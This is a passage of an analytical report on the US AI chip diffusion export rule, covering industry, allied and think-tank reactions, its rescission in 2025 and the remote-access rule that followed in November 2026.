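Oracle, an American software and cloud company, attacked the diffusion rule before its release. Nvidia, two chip-industry trade groups, several excluded allies and a number of Republicans in Congress soon joined in. The AI developer Anthropic and some AI security researchers defended the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded 67 public comments, compared with 43 on its first chip controls.

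The two sides disagreed less about the goal than about the method. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Oracle's executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2025), agreed that the United States must control the foreign training of frontier models that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work). In a February 2025 blog post, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, Microsoft asked the government to keep the rule's security standards and drop its caps. Most of the argument was about what would happen if the United States limited the number of chips that ordinary data centers in friendly countries could buy.

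### Lost markets

Critics predicted that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to China. Glueck (2024) wrote in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the plan guaranteed the United States would cede most of the world's advanced AI installations to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned of "ceding strategic markets to our competitors" in a statement quoted by the logistics company TecEx. The association had already complained to President Biden in a joint letter with SEMI, which represents makers of chipmaking tools, according to Virtualization Review (2025).

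Nvidia accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the rule would force the company to retreat from the rest of the world as it had from China (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'*, Fortune). He added that Huawei was already building AI data centers in other countries.

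Several Republicans in Congress agreed. In an April 2025 letter, seven senators told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that buyers in second-tier countries would choose cheap Chinese substitutes or develop their own technology outside US export controls (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025). They asked him to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before the compliance deadline. Representatives Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin also wrote to Lutnick, asking him to withdraw or restructure the rule (Office of Representative McCormick, 2025). They argued that American chip companies use foreign sales to fund their next designs, and compared the danger to the loss of American leadership in 5G mobile networks. Microsoft also made the 5G comparison and called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector.

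These companies had a lot of money at stake. Nvidia would have sold fewer chips in most of the world, while Microsoft and Oracle would have faced limits on where they could build. Some of their claims were exaggerated. Glueck wrote that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 percent. If he meant sales, that figure can't be right, because most of the world's AI computing power was in the United States and BIS put no limit on sales there or in the 18 allied countries. Huang also ignored those countries when he described a "retreat," as well as the small orders and approved data centers that BIS allowed almost everywhere else.

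The rule might not have reduced Nvidia's total sales in the short term. Demand for advanced chips exceeded supply, as Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) points out, so Nvidia might have sold chips in Virginia that it could not sell in Warsaw. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel had expected sales to fall because he thought the West lacked data-center space. The effect on sales depended on whether chips or data centers were scarcer, which could have changed from year to year.

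The critics had a better case about the longer term. Microsoft said its customers in second-tier countries needed to be confident that they could buy more computing power in later years, and were already worried. A company that expects to reach a limit in 2027 has a reason to look for another supplier in 2025, even if it has all the chips it needs for now.

A researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that American developers need users around the world because they can learn from the data those users generate. This is a weak objection to the diffusion rule, which left foreign customers free to use American models through apps and APIs. The objection applies more to customers that insist on running a closed model on their own servers, but developers usually learn less from those customers.

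### Could Huawei have filled the gap?

Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia in second-tier countries in 2025. Firstpost's *Huawei eyes AI chip foothold in foreign markets* cites a former Trump administration official who expected the company to make 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for China, where demand exceeded a million. Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about 79 percent of an H100's computing power, according to figures in Anthropic's comment. Even if all 200,000 had been 910Cs, they would have equalled about 158,000 H100s. Exporting all of them would have supplied only about three countries with as much computing power as the diffusion rule allowed each under ordinary licences.

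The official's estimate left out a stockpile of 2.9 million processor dies, the silicon inside finished chips, which Huawei had reportedly obtained from TSMC. Each 910C contains two dies, so the stockpile might have yielded 1.45 million chips, equivalent to more than a million H100s. This is the best evidence that Huawei could have become a serious exporter. But each chip would also have needed high-bandwidth memory, which BIS had restricted in December 2024, and Chinese customers could have bought the whole supply.

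A writer for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used assumptions much more generous to Huawei, with 800,000 of its chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Even then, Huawei's total computing power would be only 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The writer was arguing for keeping export controls on China, but the 2025 assumption was double the highest public estimate.

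Huawei's known export offers were small. The company offered a few thousand of its older 910B chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, according to The Exchange Asia's *Huawei Pursues AI Chip Exports to Middle East and Asia*. Firstpost reports a possible deal for about 3,000 chips in Malaysia and quotes a source who called talks with Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority "advanced". The Malaysian order would have equalled at most about 2,400 H100s. Under the diffusion rule, two Malaysian companies together could have bought more than that from Nvidia in a year without a licence.

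Malaysia also shows that buyers of Chinese chips had to consider the American reaction. In May 2025 a minister announced that the country would be the first outside China to deploy Huawei's Ascend chips, but within days the government was playing this down (Fortune, 2025). BIS had just warned that using certain Ascend chips might break US law, because Huawei had probably made them in violation of export controls. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that the warning applied to foreign companies as well as American ones. Low exports therefore don't prove that foreign buyers had no interest in Huawei's chips, since some may have wanted them but feared the consequences.

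Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported in July that Trump officials who favoured large sales of American chips to the Gulf saw Huawei's efforts as another reason for such sales.

By 2026 Huawei was a much stronger competitor, at least at home. It expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, while Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei's Eric Xu also said Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported that the company was exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt and planned to sell a new chip, the Ascend 960, from 2027, although it still trailed Nvidia's best products.

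The Chinese market supports the critics' claim that Huawei can replace Nvidia in markets it leaves. But China is unusual because its government wants companies to use domestic chips and the United States had barred them from buying Nvidia's best ones. A company in Poland or India would have faced a limit rather than a ban, and could have rented any further computing power from an American cloud company.

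Huawei's foreign plans also did not depend on the diffusion rule. Zuhair reports in *Huawei Now Looks to Expand AI Chip Sales Beyond China* that Huawei hoped to sell its Ascend 950 in South Korea, a first-tier country that could have bought unlimited American chips under the rule. The substitution argument is therefore weak for 2025 to 2027, the years BIS's caps covered. It would have become stronger if BIS had kept tight caps for longer and Huawei had solved its production problems.

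The Chinese government condemned the rule. The commerce ministry said the Biden administration had "abused export control measures" and harmed companies around the world, including American ones, and promised to take "necessary measures", according to CGTN's *China vows 'necessary measures' after U.S. AI export controls* (2025). The next day, a foreign ministry spokesman accused the United States of using trade and technology to suppress China, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025* (2025). A government can object to a policy that would help some of its companies, so these objections do not refute Microsoft's claim that the rule was a gift to China.

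### Allies in the second tier

On the day BIS issued the rule, European Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič protested in a joint statement on behalf of the EU countries outside the first tier. They said the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits. They called such purchases "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and said they would take the matter up with the next administration.

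The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) announced a debate for 11 February and listed the 17 EU member states excluded from the rule's top tier. MEPs had complained in a question to the Commission that the tiers divided the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. They had a point about the single market, since moving chips between member states could have required US permission.

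Poland, which considers itself one of America's closest allies, reacted more strongly. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs expressed concern to the US ambassador two days after the announcement, and the Americans agreed to further talks, according to the ministry's *Press release following MFA Undersecretary of State Jakub Wiśniewski's meeting* (2025). President Andrzej Duda said the decision would hurt Poland, according to Small Wars Journal. In the Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), three Polish technology associations asked the embassy to put the country in the first tier.

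Dariusz Standerski, a Polish deputy digital affairs minister, called the decision "irresponsible" and said the outgoing administration could not give a specific reason for it, according to a news report on Froggyweb. His superior, Krzysztof Gawkowski, raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance in Paris. But Notes from Poland (2025) reported that Standerski had also admitted Poland was using less than 10 percent of its new limit. That would be fewer than 5,000 H100s. He expected no serious effect on Polish AI in 2025 or 2026, but called the limit a long-term problem.

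Switzerland hired the American law firm Akin Gump to help it gain full access to AI chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. Economics minister Guy Parmelin complained that the classification was not transparent, Digitec reported. In *U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips Severely Restrict Switzerland's AI Potential*, the Swiss technology group CH++ went further and called the rule a threat to the country's technological sovereignty.

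Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discussed the restrictions with Lutnick and said afterward that the Americans planned to remove them. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* was less optimistic and expected the United States to ask for something in return. The newspaper suggested that Israel was in the second tier because it had not passed the rules that the United States had wanted since 2021 to stop technology from leaking to China. This explanation would fit the first of BIS's two tests for the top tier, but BIS never confirmed it.

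Globes expected most Israeli companies and institutions to need no licence because their orders would be small. It was more worried that American cloud companies would build elsewhere and founders would start their AI companies abroad. The Israeli defence ministry had begun to speed up its chip purchases to avoid having to explain to the United States how it planned to use them.

Indian officials were calmer. One said that the rule was "not an immediate crisis" but that India would raise it through an existing technology partnership with the United States, according to Outlook Business. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that participants at an April 2025 meeting of Indian and American officials, companies and experts wanted the caps to reflect a country's population, its use of AI and its friendliness to the United States. They also asked for simpler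 requirements, though the meeting's organisers considered the reasons for the rule sound.

An executive from an American chip company told the meeting that India would soon exceed its allocation. BIS measured allocations in computing power, so about 17,000 next-generation chips would have used as much of the allocation as 50,000 H100s. The executive also expected the 7 percent limit on American cloud companies to affect those that already had large operations in India. A year later, after the US had abandoned the rule in practice, Business Today (2026) wrote that the rule could have significantly slowed India's government-backed AI projects and data-center construction.

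All of these governments asked mainly for better treatment for themselves or their own bloc. Poland and Switzerland wanted full access, Israel wanted to be free of the restrictions, and the Commission wanted unlimited sales to the EU. Their most convincing complaint was the lack of an explanation, since BIS had not published its assessments of individual countries. The practical harm varied a lot by country. Poland had plenty of room under its allocation, while India might soon have used up an allocation of the same size.

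### Complexity and enforcement

Microsoft proposed the most specific alternative of any large company. It asked BIS to remove the quantitative caps, stop placing friendly countries in a second tier, and simplify the rule, which filled 41 pages of the Federal Register. But it supported strict security standards for data centers, restrictions on how customers could use AI, and more resources for the Commerce Department to process applications and catch smugglers.

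Microsoft had practical reasons to dislike the caps. It could probably have met the requirement to keep half of its computing power in the United States, since it planned to spend more than half of that year's $80 billion AI infrastructure budget there. The limits on individual countries were a bigger problem, because it had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland and wanted to build data centers near its customers in other second-tier countries.

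Microsoft's proposal might have preserved much of what BIS wanted. Approved data-center operators needed permission to train the most capable models in second-tier countries, and this condition could have kept frontier training in the first tier even without a cap on chips. But it would have depended on honest reporting. Without a cap, an operator that met the security standard could still break its promises and use a very large cluster for a forbidden training run.

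Oracle objected to the standards that Microsoft wanted to keep. Glueck wrote that thousands of commercial data centers did not meet FedRAMP High, the US government standard, and had no reason to. He expected the requirement to change the economics of building data centers around the world. Oracle knew from experience how demanding the process was. Glueck also asked how the rule would apply to existing sites, banks that run cloud equipment on their own premises, and clouds built for foreign governments.

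He was writing about a draft, and some of his criticisms do not fit the published rule. He said companies would have 60 days to comply, but BIS gave them 120. He also dismissed the exception for small orders as almost meaningless because he said it had country-specific caps, but the published rule set the limit per buyer. Nvidia's complaint that BIS was controlling technology found in gaming PCs was also weak, since the rule had an exception for gaming chips.

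Glueck suggested that the government instead identify the world's very large clusters, find out who controls and uses them, and regulate only those. He argued that nobody could hide such a cluster because it uses so much electricity. This is a reasonable way to find the largest training runs, but it would miss smaller ones such as DeepSeek-V3's, whose chips needed only about 3 megawatts.

Opponents and supporters both doubted that BIS could run a worldwide licensing system with the resources it had. The seven senators wrote that the rule would be difficult for companies to comply with and "even harder" for the government to enforce. Anthropic and Microsoft asked for more money for the agency. Yudilevich, in a Times of Israel blog post, thought the need to prepare and hire staff was a valid reason to postpone the rule. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, lists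 limited enforceability and vague language among the main criticisms by companies, allies and experts.

The text partly supports these doubts. Officials would have had to settle its contradictions about allocations and national quotas while processing applications, checking reports and inspecting data centers. But the exceptions would have spared BIS from reviewing most small orders, and one approval could have replaced many licenses for a large cloud company.

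### The case for the rule

Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule, strengthen it and enforce it on time. The company expected extremely powerful AI as soon as late 2026 or 2027 and believed the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so it regarded even a short delay as dangerous. In its submission of 29 April 2025, it argued that American chips were still far ahead of Chinese ones and that the United States should use this lead while it lasted.

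Anthropic compared chips by how much computing they deliver for a given amount of electricity. Huawei's 910C delivered half as much as Nvidia's GB200 and only 14 percent more than the 2019 Ascend chip. It also cited Epoch AI's finding that, since late 2021, leading American developers had increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese ones about threefold. If those rates continued for three years, the ratio of American to Chinese training compute would grow almost fivefold.

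Anthropic quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had said that the embargo on advanced chips was his company's main constraint and that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Anthropic argued that pausing the rule would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile chips. They had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before the United States restricted them in April.

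Most of this evidence supports export controls on China and has little bearing on whether Poland should have a cap. It is relevant to the diffusion rule only to the extent that Chinese companies were getting chips through other countries. Anthropic argued that they were, often with the help of shell companies, and that a worldwide licence requirement would make this harder. Microsoft, which opposed the caps, agreed that BIS should do more to stop diversion.

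Anthropic asked for three main changes:

- Countries with strong data-center security and export controls should be able to move up a tier or obtain more chips, perhaps by signing agreements with the United States. Countries with a high risk of smuggling should have to sign one before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies.
- BIS should lower the limit of 1,700 H100s on orders without a licence. An order of that size cost about $40 million, and Anthropic considered it a smuggling risk. It left the new figure to the officials who review buyers.
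- BIS should have more money and staff for enforcement.

The first request would have answered part of the allies' complaint by giving a country like Poland a way to earn better treatment. The second would have made the rule harder on universities and small companies, and Anthropic acknowledged that officials would have to weigh the risk of smuggling against the burden on ordinary business.

Anthropic summarized its position the next day in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). An Nvidia spokesperson responded that American companies should innovate instead of telling "tall tales" about people smuggling chips in fake pregnancy bumps or with live lobsters. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interests and that it stood by its submission.

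Nvidia was partly right about Anthropic's smuggling examples. Anthropic had cited press reports for both the fake baby bump and the lobster shipment. The lobster shipment did contain Nvidia chips, but the woman with the fake bump was carrying Intel processors for ordinary computers. In another of Anthropic's cases, smugglers sent 53,000 chips worth $12 million to China. At about $230 each, these cannot have been advanced AI chips, which cost a hundred times as much. A Singaporean case involving $390 million worth of servers was much more relevant, but Nvidia did not address it in its reply.

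Both companies also had commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia wanted to sell to as many customers as possible. Anthropic needed large numbers of scarce chips and competed with foreign developers, so it could have benefited if those developers had bought fewer chips.

Researchers who supported controls usually treated computing power as a source of national influence. Lennart Heim of RAND defended the rule on these grounds in January but criticised its fixed tiers. In its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, called computing power the most promising means of steering AI power towards the United States and its allies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended that if the government weakened the existing protections, it should at least require cloud companies to check the identity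 of customers using frontier amounts of computing power. It also wanted the United States to promote its own AI products abroad, so that allies would get more than restrictions.

### Keeping frontier training at home

Anthropic argued for the caps themselves as a way to keep data center construction in the United States. It warned that foreign governments were offering American companies large sums and plenty of energy, and that chips and power equipment were too scarce for companies to build enough both at home and abroad. It wrote that within three to five years, the United States might depend on foreign data centers to run models and perhaps even to train them. It cited solar panels and batteries as industries that had begun in the United States but that Chinese companies now dominated.

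This concern had support from both parties in Congress. In July 2025, two months after the Commerce Department stopped enforcing the rule, Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican senator Mike Rounds wrote to the secretaries of commerce and state (Senate Banking Committee website, 2025). They called the rule "overly complicated and burdensome" but asked the government to replace it with one that would encourage companies to keep most of their computing power for frontier training in the United States and would set strong security requirements for data centers abroad.

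Even among Republicans, opposition to the rule did not always mean opposition to its main aim. The seven senators who wanted to withdraw it in April worried about losing customers, while Warren and Rounds worried about losing data centers. A cap on chips worsens the loss of customers but reduces the loss of data centers. BIS had also included a minimum share of computing power to be kept at home, which would have addressed Warren and Rounds's concern more directly than the cap, with less effect on a Polish company that wanted to buy its own chips.

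### Concentration of power

Some critics objected that the rule would reserve the most advanced AI for a few countries. Piotr Sankowski, a Polish computer scientist who had led a state-funded AI research center, wrote that second-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence", according to Notes from Poland. PISM, a Polish research institute, expected that such countries might have to import the most advanced models (*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*). CH++'s warning about Swiss sovereignty reflects a similar concern.

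They had understood the rule correctly, since BIS meant to keep second-tier countries from reaching the frontier. API access to American models would not have given these countries control, because the developer or the US government could have cut off that access.

Other critics were more concerned about the rule's effect on companies. Just Security had suggested that it might entrench the largest American cloud providers. Glueck rejected the idea that these providers needed such protection, and wrote that the government should "get out of the way". His objection has some weight because Oracle might have qualified for the worldwide approval that favoured the largest providers. New French or Japanese developers could also still have competed with American ones.

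Supporters mostly defended the concentration of computing power instead of denying it. IAPS openly wanted to steer AI power towards the United States and its allies, and Anthropic told Fortune that American leadership would help "the values of freedom and democracy shape the future of AI". BIS had instead argued in the rule's preamble that model weights are safer in trusted countries.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discussed how export controls might relate to a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. The response covered American export policy in general, but treated chip controls as part of a larger effort to prevent a disaster.

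Fewer, larger clusters would be easier to guard, inspect and, if necessary, shut down, but the rule would have secured only part of this benefit. It set security standards for approved data centers abroad and for exported weights, but not for American developers that kept their weights at home. It also gave officials no power to stop a dangerous training run in the United States. The supporters' argument therefore depended on American companies and their government using the resulting power well, and the excluded countries would have had no formal say in how it was used.

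### What later events can test

Because BIS never enforced the caps, later events are better evidence about what happened without them than about what they would have done.

Anthropic warned about data centers moving abroad. In November 2026 the largest known AI data center was still in Memphis, so the United States had not lost its lead in the first 18 months without the caps. But Anthropic was writing about the next three to five years, and G42 plans to greatly expand its Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates by 2028.

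Events have also weakened one of Anthropic's claims about China. It cited a DeepSeek assessment that Chinese chips and software were years away from being a workable alternative to American ones. A year later, in April 2026, DeepSeek released V4, a model it had optimised for Huawei's chips and software, according to Tom's Hardware. That makes Huawei more attractive to buyers who mainly want to run models, although it does not show that they could train a frontier model on its chips.

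Huang's claim that Huawei was "already stepping in" looks premature for 2025, when the company was offering a few thousand older chips at a time. Huawei's success in China by 2026 makes the long-term warning more credible. Nobody can say how many second-tier buyers would have chosen Huawei under a cap, how much revenue American companies would have lost, or whether BIS could have handled the applications. Poland, Switzerland and Israel never found out whether they could have negotiated their way into the first tier.

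## Why was the rule dropped, and what replaced it?

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies, held back innovation, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told officials not to enforce the rule. The department promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement rule, but gave no date for either.

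BIS took 18 months to issue the formal notice, which it included in a November 2026 rule. That rule's main purpose was to limit how much computing power data centers could rent to Chinese companies.

### The stated reasons and the Gulf trip

The complaint that the rule was burdensome had some basis. Sellers would have needed certificates or licences for many shipments that had required no paperwork in 2024, and would have had to follow a text that contradicted itself on country allocations and national quotas.

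The diplomatic complaint applied to some countries more than others. The second tier was a clear downgrade for companies in Poland, Switzerland and Malaysia, which had been free to buy any number of chips. The exception for small orders would have been an improvement for universities and smaller companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had needed licences since 2023.

Neither reason required the department to abandon the whole rule. Microsoft had proposed removing the caps and tiers but keeping the security standards for data centers, which would have satisfied most of the foreign governments and much of the industry. The department also stopped enforcing the control on model weights, even though only a handful of models were large enough to be covered in May 2025.

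The timing suggests that President Trump's Gulf trip was another reason for dropping the rule. He arrived in Riyadh on the day of the announcement, at the start of a trip to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE. All three countries were in the second tier, and he could hardly have offered them large numbers of chips while his officials prepared to enforce caps two days later.

But the administration had turned against the rule before he left. Seven Republican senators had asked for its withdrawal in April, and the Commerce Department had said the week before the trip that it would replace the rule with a simpler one. The compliance deadline of 15 May would have forced a decision that week anyway. The trip better explains why the administration then negotiated with governments one at a time. Gulf buyers still needed the licences that BIS had required since 2023, but officials could now negotiate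 how many chips each country would get.

### Guidance on Huawei, diversion and training

BIS issued three pieces of guidance with the announcement. The first concerned Huawei's Ascend chips. The department initially said that using them anywhere in the world broke US law, but soon softened this to a warning that users risked breaking the law.

The second helped sellers recognise buyers who might pass chips on to China. One warning sign was a data center that could not show it had enough power and cooling to run the chips it was ordering.

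The third concerned chips used to train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS told exporters and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew that such a model would support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. This applied older restrictions to a new case and did not restrict most rentals. A cloud company could still rent 10,000 H100s to a Chinese developer training an ordinary chatbot. In the November 2026 rule, BIS instead limited the amount of computing power, whether or not the customer had a military purpose.

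### A regulation that nobody enforced

An agency has to publish an amendment to repeal a regulation, and a press release is not enough. Until the amendment is published, the text stays in the Code of Federal Regulations. For example, Nvidia would still have needed a licence under the regulation to sell 60,000 H100s to a Malaysian company in early 2026. The Commerce Department had promised not to punish exporters who went without one, but it could withdraw that promise.

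This arrangement worked well enough for the new parts of the diffusion rule, such as the country allocations, but caused more trouble for the parts that had rewritten earlier controls. Morrison Foerster describes a lack of clarity after May 2025 about provisions that had put older BIS guidance into the regulation or reinforced it.

The most serious doubt was whether exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as they had since November 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that this requirement was originally in its own section, 744.23, and covered both the most powerful chips (3A090.a) and the weaker ones (3A090.b). In January 2025 BIS moved the part about the most powerful chips into section 742.6, making it part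 of the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement. Four months later the Commerce Department said it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

A seller could therefore ask whether the older control had been suspended along with the worldwide requirement that had absorbed it. Oddly, the requirement for the stronger chips was in doubt, while the one for the weaker chips was still in its old section and clearly applied.

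Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS was responding to questions from industry when it confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters still needed the licence. BIS reasoned that this requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so the promise not to enforce the new requirements had never applied to it. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the guidance resolved an ambiguity that the rollback had created.

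Quartz (2026) reports that a BIS spokesperson presented the guidance as a restatement of rules "in place since 2023", and that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to buy advanced chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap that might have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, and cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials disputed whether any gap had existed. The 18-month figure is too high, since just over 12 months passed between the announcement and the clarification.

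BIS has the better legal argument. The regulation required a licence for these sales throughout, both under the worldwide requirement and under a control inherited from 2023, and nobody had repealed it. Still, a company that read the May 2025 announcement broadly might have shipped chips in good faith. BIS seems to have considered this possible. It wrote in the same guidance that bona fide data-center operators did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". BIS would have had little reason to add this if it had been sure that no one bought chips during the period of doubt.

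### Deals and export promotion

The Trump administration negotiated chip sales with individual governments, most prominently those of the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and did not publish a general replacement for the tiers. The Biden administration had also started with negotiations, over G42's licences, before it wrote standard terms. Negotiation let the Trump administration ask each government for different concessions and gave the largest buyers a chance at more chips than the published quotas allowed. Smaller countries had less to offer and no published terms to rely on.

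The administration also began to promote American AI abroad. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to set up an American AI exports programme. Groups of companies could propose complete packages of chips and servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications for particular uses. The government would select some packages and support them with diplomacy and with federal loans and guarantees.

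The diffusion rule and the exports programme were both meant to get other countries to build their AI on American technology. The Biden administration tried to use access to scarce chips as a reward for meeting its conditions. The Trump administration treated the sale itself as the main source of influence, on the theory that a country that has built its public services on American chips and models is unlikely to switch to Chinese ones.

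Companies that joined the programme still had to follow export controls. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) warned clients not to mistake the promotion of the American "AI stack" for an end to those controls. It added that industry, the executive branch and Congress were divided over the conditions on chip exports, which some thought too weak and others thought so strict that they made sales effectively impossible.

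In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed part of its policy on China. It stopped presuming that it would deny licences to export certain advanced chips to China and Macau, and began to review applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A Chinese company might therefore be able to import, under licence, some chips that it could previously use only by renting them abroad.

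### How the remote access rule came about

Meanwhile, on 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill would let BIS directly regulate foreign use of controlled chips over the internet. Many people believed BIS lacked this power because it had taken the view in 2009 that renting out computing capacity was not an export.

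BIS found a way to act under its existing authority. Before the November 2026 rule appeared, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was completing a measure to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in data centers in other countries, and suggested that the measure could help the department answer its critics.

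The final push for the rule came during a scandal over chip sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before BIS released the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. That is probably right about the timing, but the House had voted on the same problem ten months earlier, and CSET had pointed it out in 2023.

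The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the unusual step of crediting the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with both ordering and writing the remote access rule (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). The wording could mean that the White House had lost confidence in BIS, or that BIS wanted to distance itself from the rule.

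The title of the press release reflects an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The rule therefore uses "SI semiconductors" and "SI models" for the same chips and models as before.

### Limits on serving Chinese customers

BIS released the text on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published three days later. Like the diffusion rule, it was an interim final rule, and the public had 60 days to comment. But companies had no general grace period this time.

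The main new control, section 744.24, covers advanced chips sent to data centers anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the data center will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. More than 20 countries are under arms embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by avoiding questions.

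BIS still does not treat renting out computing power as an export. It regulates the delivery of the chips, and whether a licence is needed depends on who will use them. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that BIS has considerably narrowed the exemption without entirely reversing its 2009 position.

A cloud company in Osaka can therefore rent chips to Alibaba without exporting anything, but Nvidia may need a licence to deliver the chips if it knows about the arrangement.

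"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, about 760 H100s. That is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the diffusion rule let almost any company buy each year without a licence. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, but 760 chips of that speed could have trained DeepSeek-V3 in about five months.

The limit applies to a single data center or to a group of linked ones. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers count as linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected providers without crossing the limit, and use them for separate experiments or to serve customers. If it connected them to train one large model, the sites might count as linked.

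As BIS words it, the control covers chips destined for a data center that serves such customers, not only the chips those customers will use. If the Osaka company ordered 20,000 H100s and planned to rent 1,000 of them to Alibaba, the seller would apparently need a licence for the whole order. This gives large cloud companies a strong reason to turn Chinese customers away or serve them from separate sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating customers this way.

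The control also covers more types of chip than the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement did. It applies to the weaker 3A090.b chips as well as the strongest ones, though not to high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Foreign-made products are normally exempt from US controls if they contain only a small share of American parts, but BIS does not allow that exemption here.

If a data center begins serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips, BIS treats this as a new use that needs its own licence, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already providing more than 12 million TPP to such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough, so they depend on how fast BIS works. Those that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions". This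 is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs each new generation of chips, even if BIS would have trouble proving that the company's existing rentals broke the law. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops or posts on social media, which may matter a great deal to TikTok's owner, ByteDance. But a customer can switch the same chips from running a recommender system to training a language model. A provider relying on the exemption would have to know what its customer was doing, and many customers consider that confidential.

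### Licences for five more countries

BIS also restored the country-based licence requirements it had used before the diffusion rule. These requirements cover most of the Middle East and Central Asia, as well as the arms-embargoed countries. It then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

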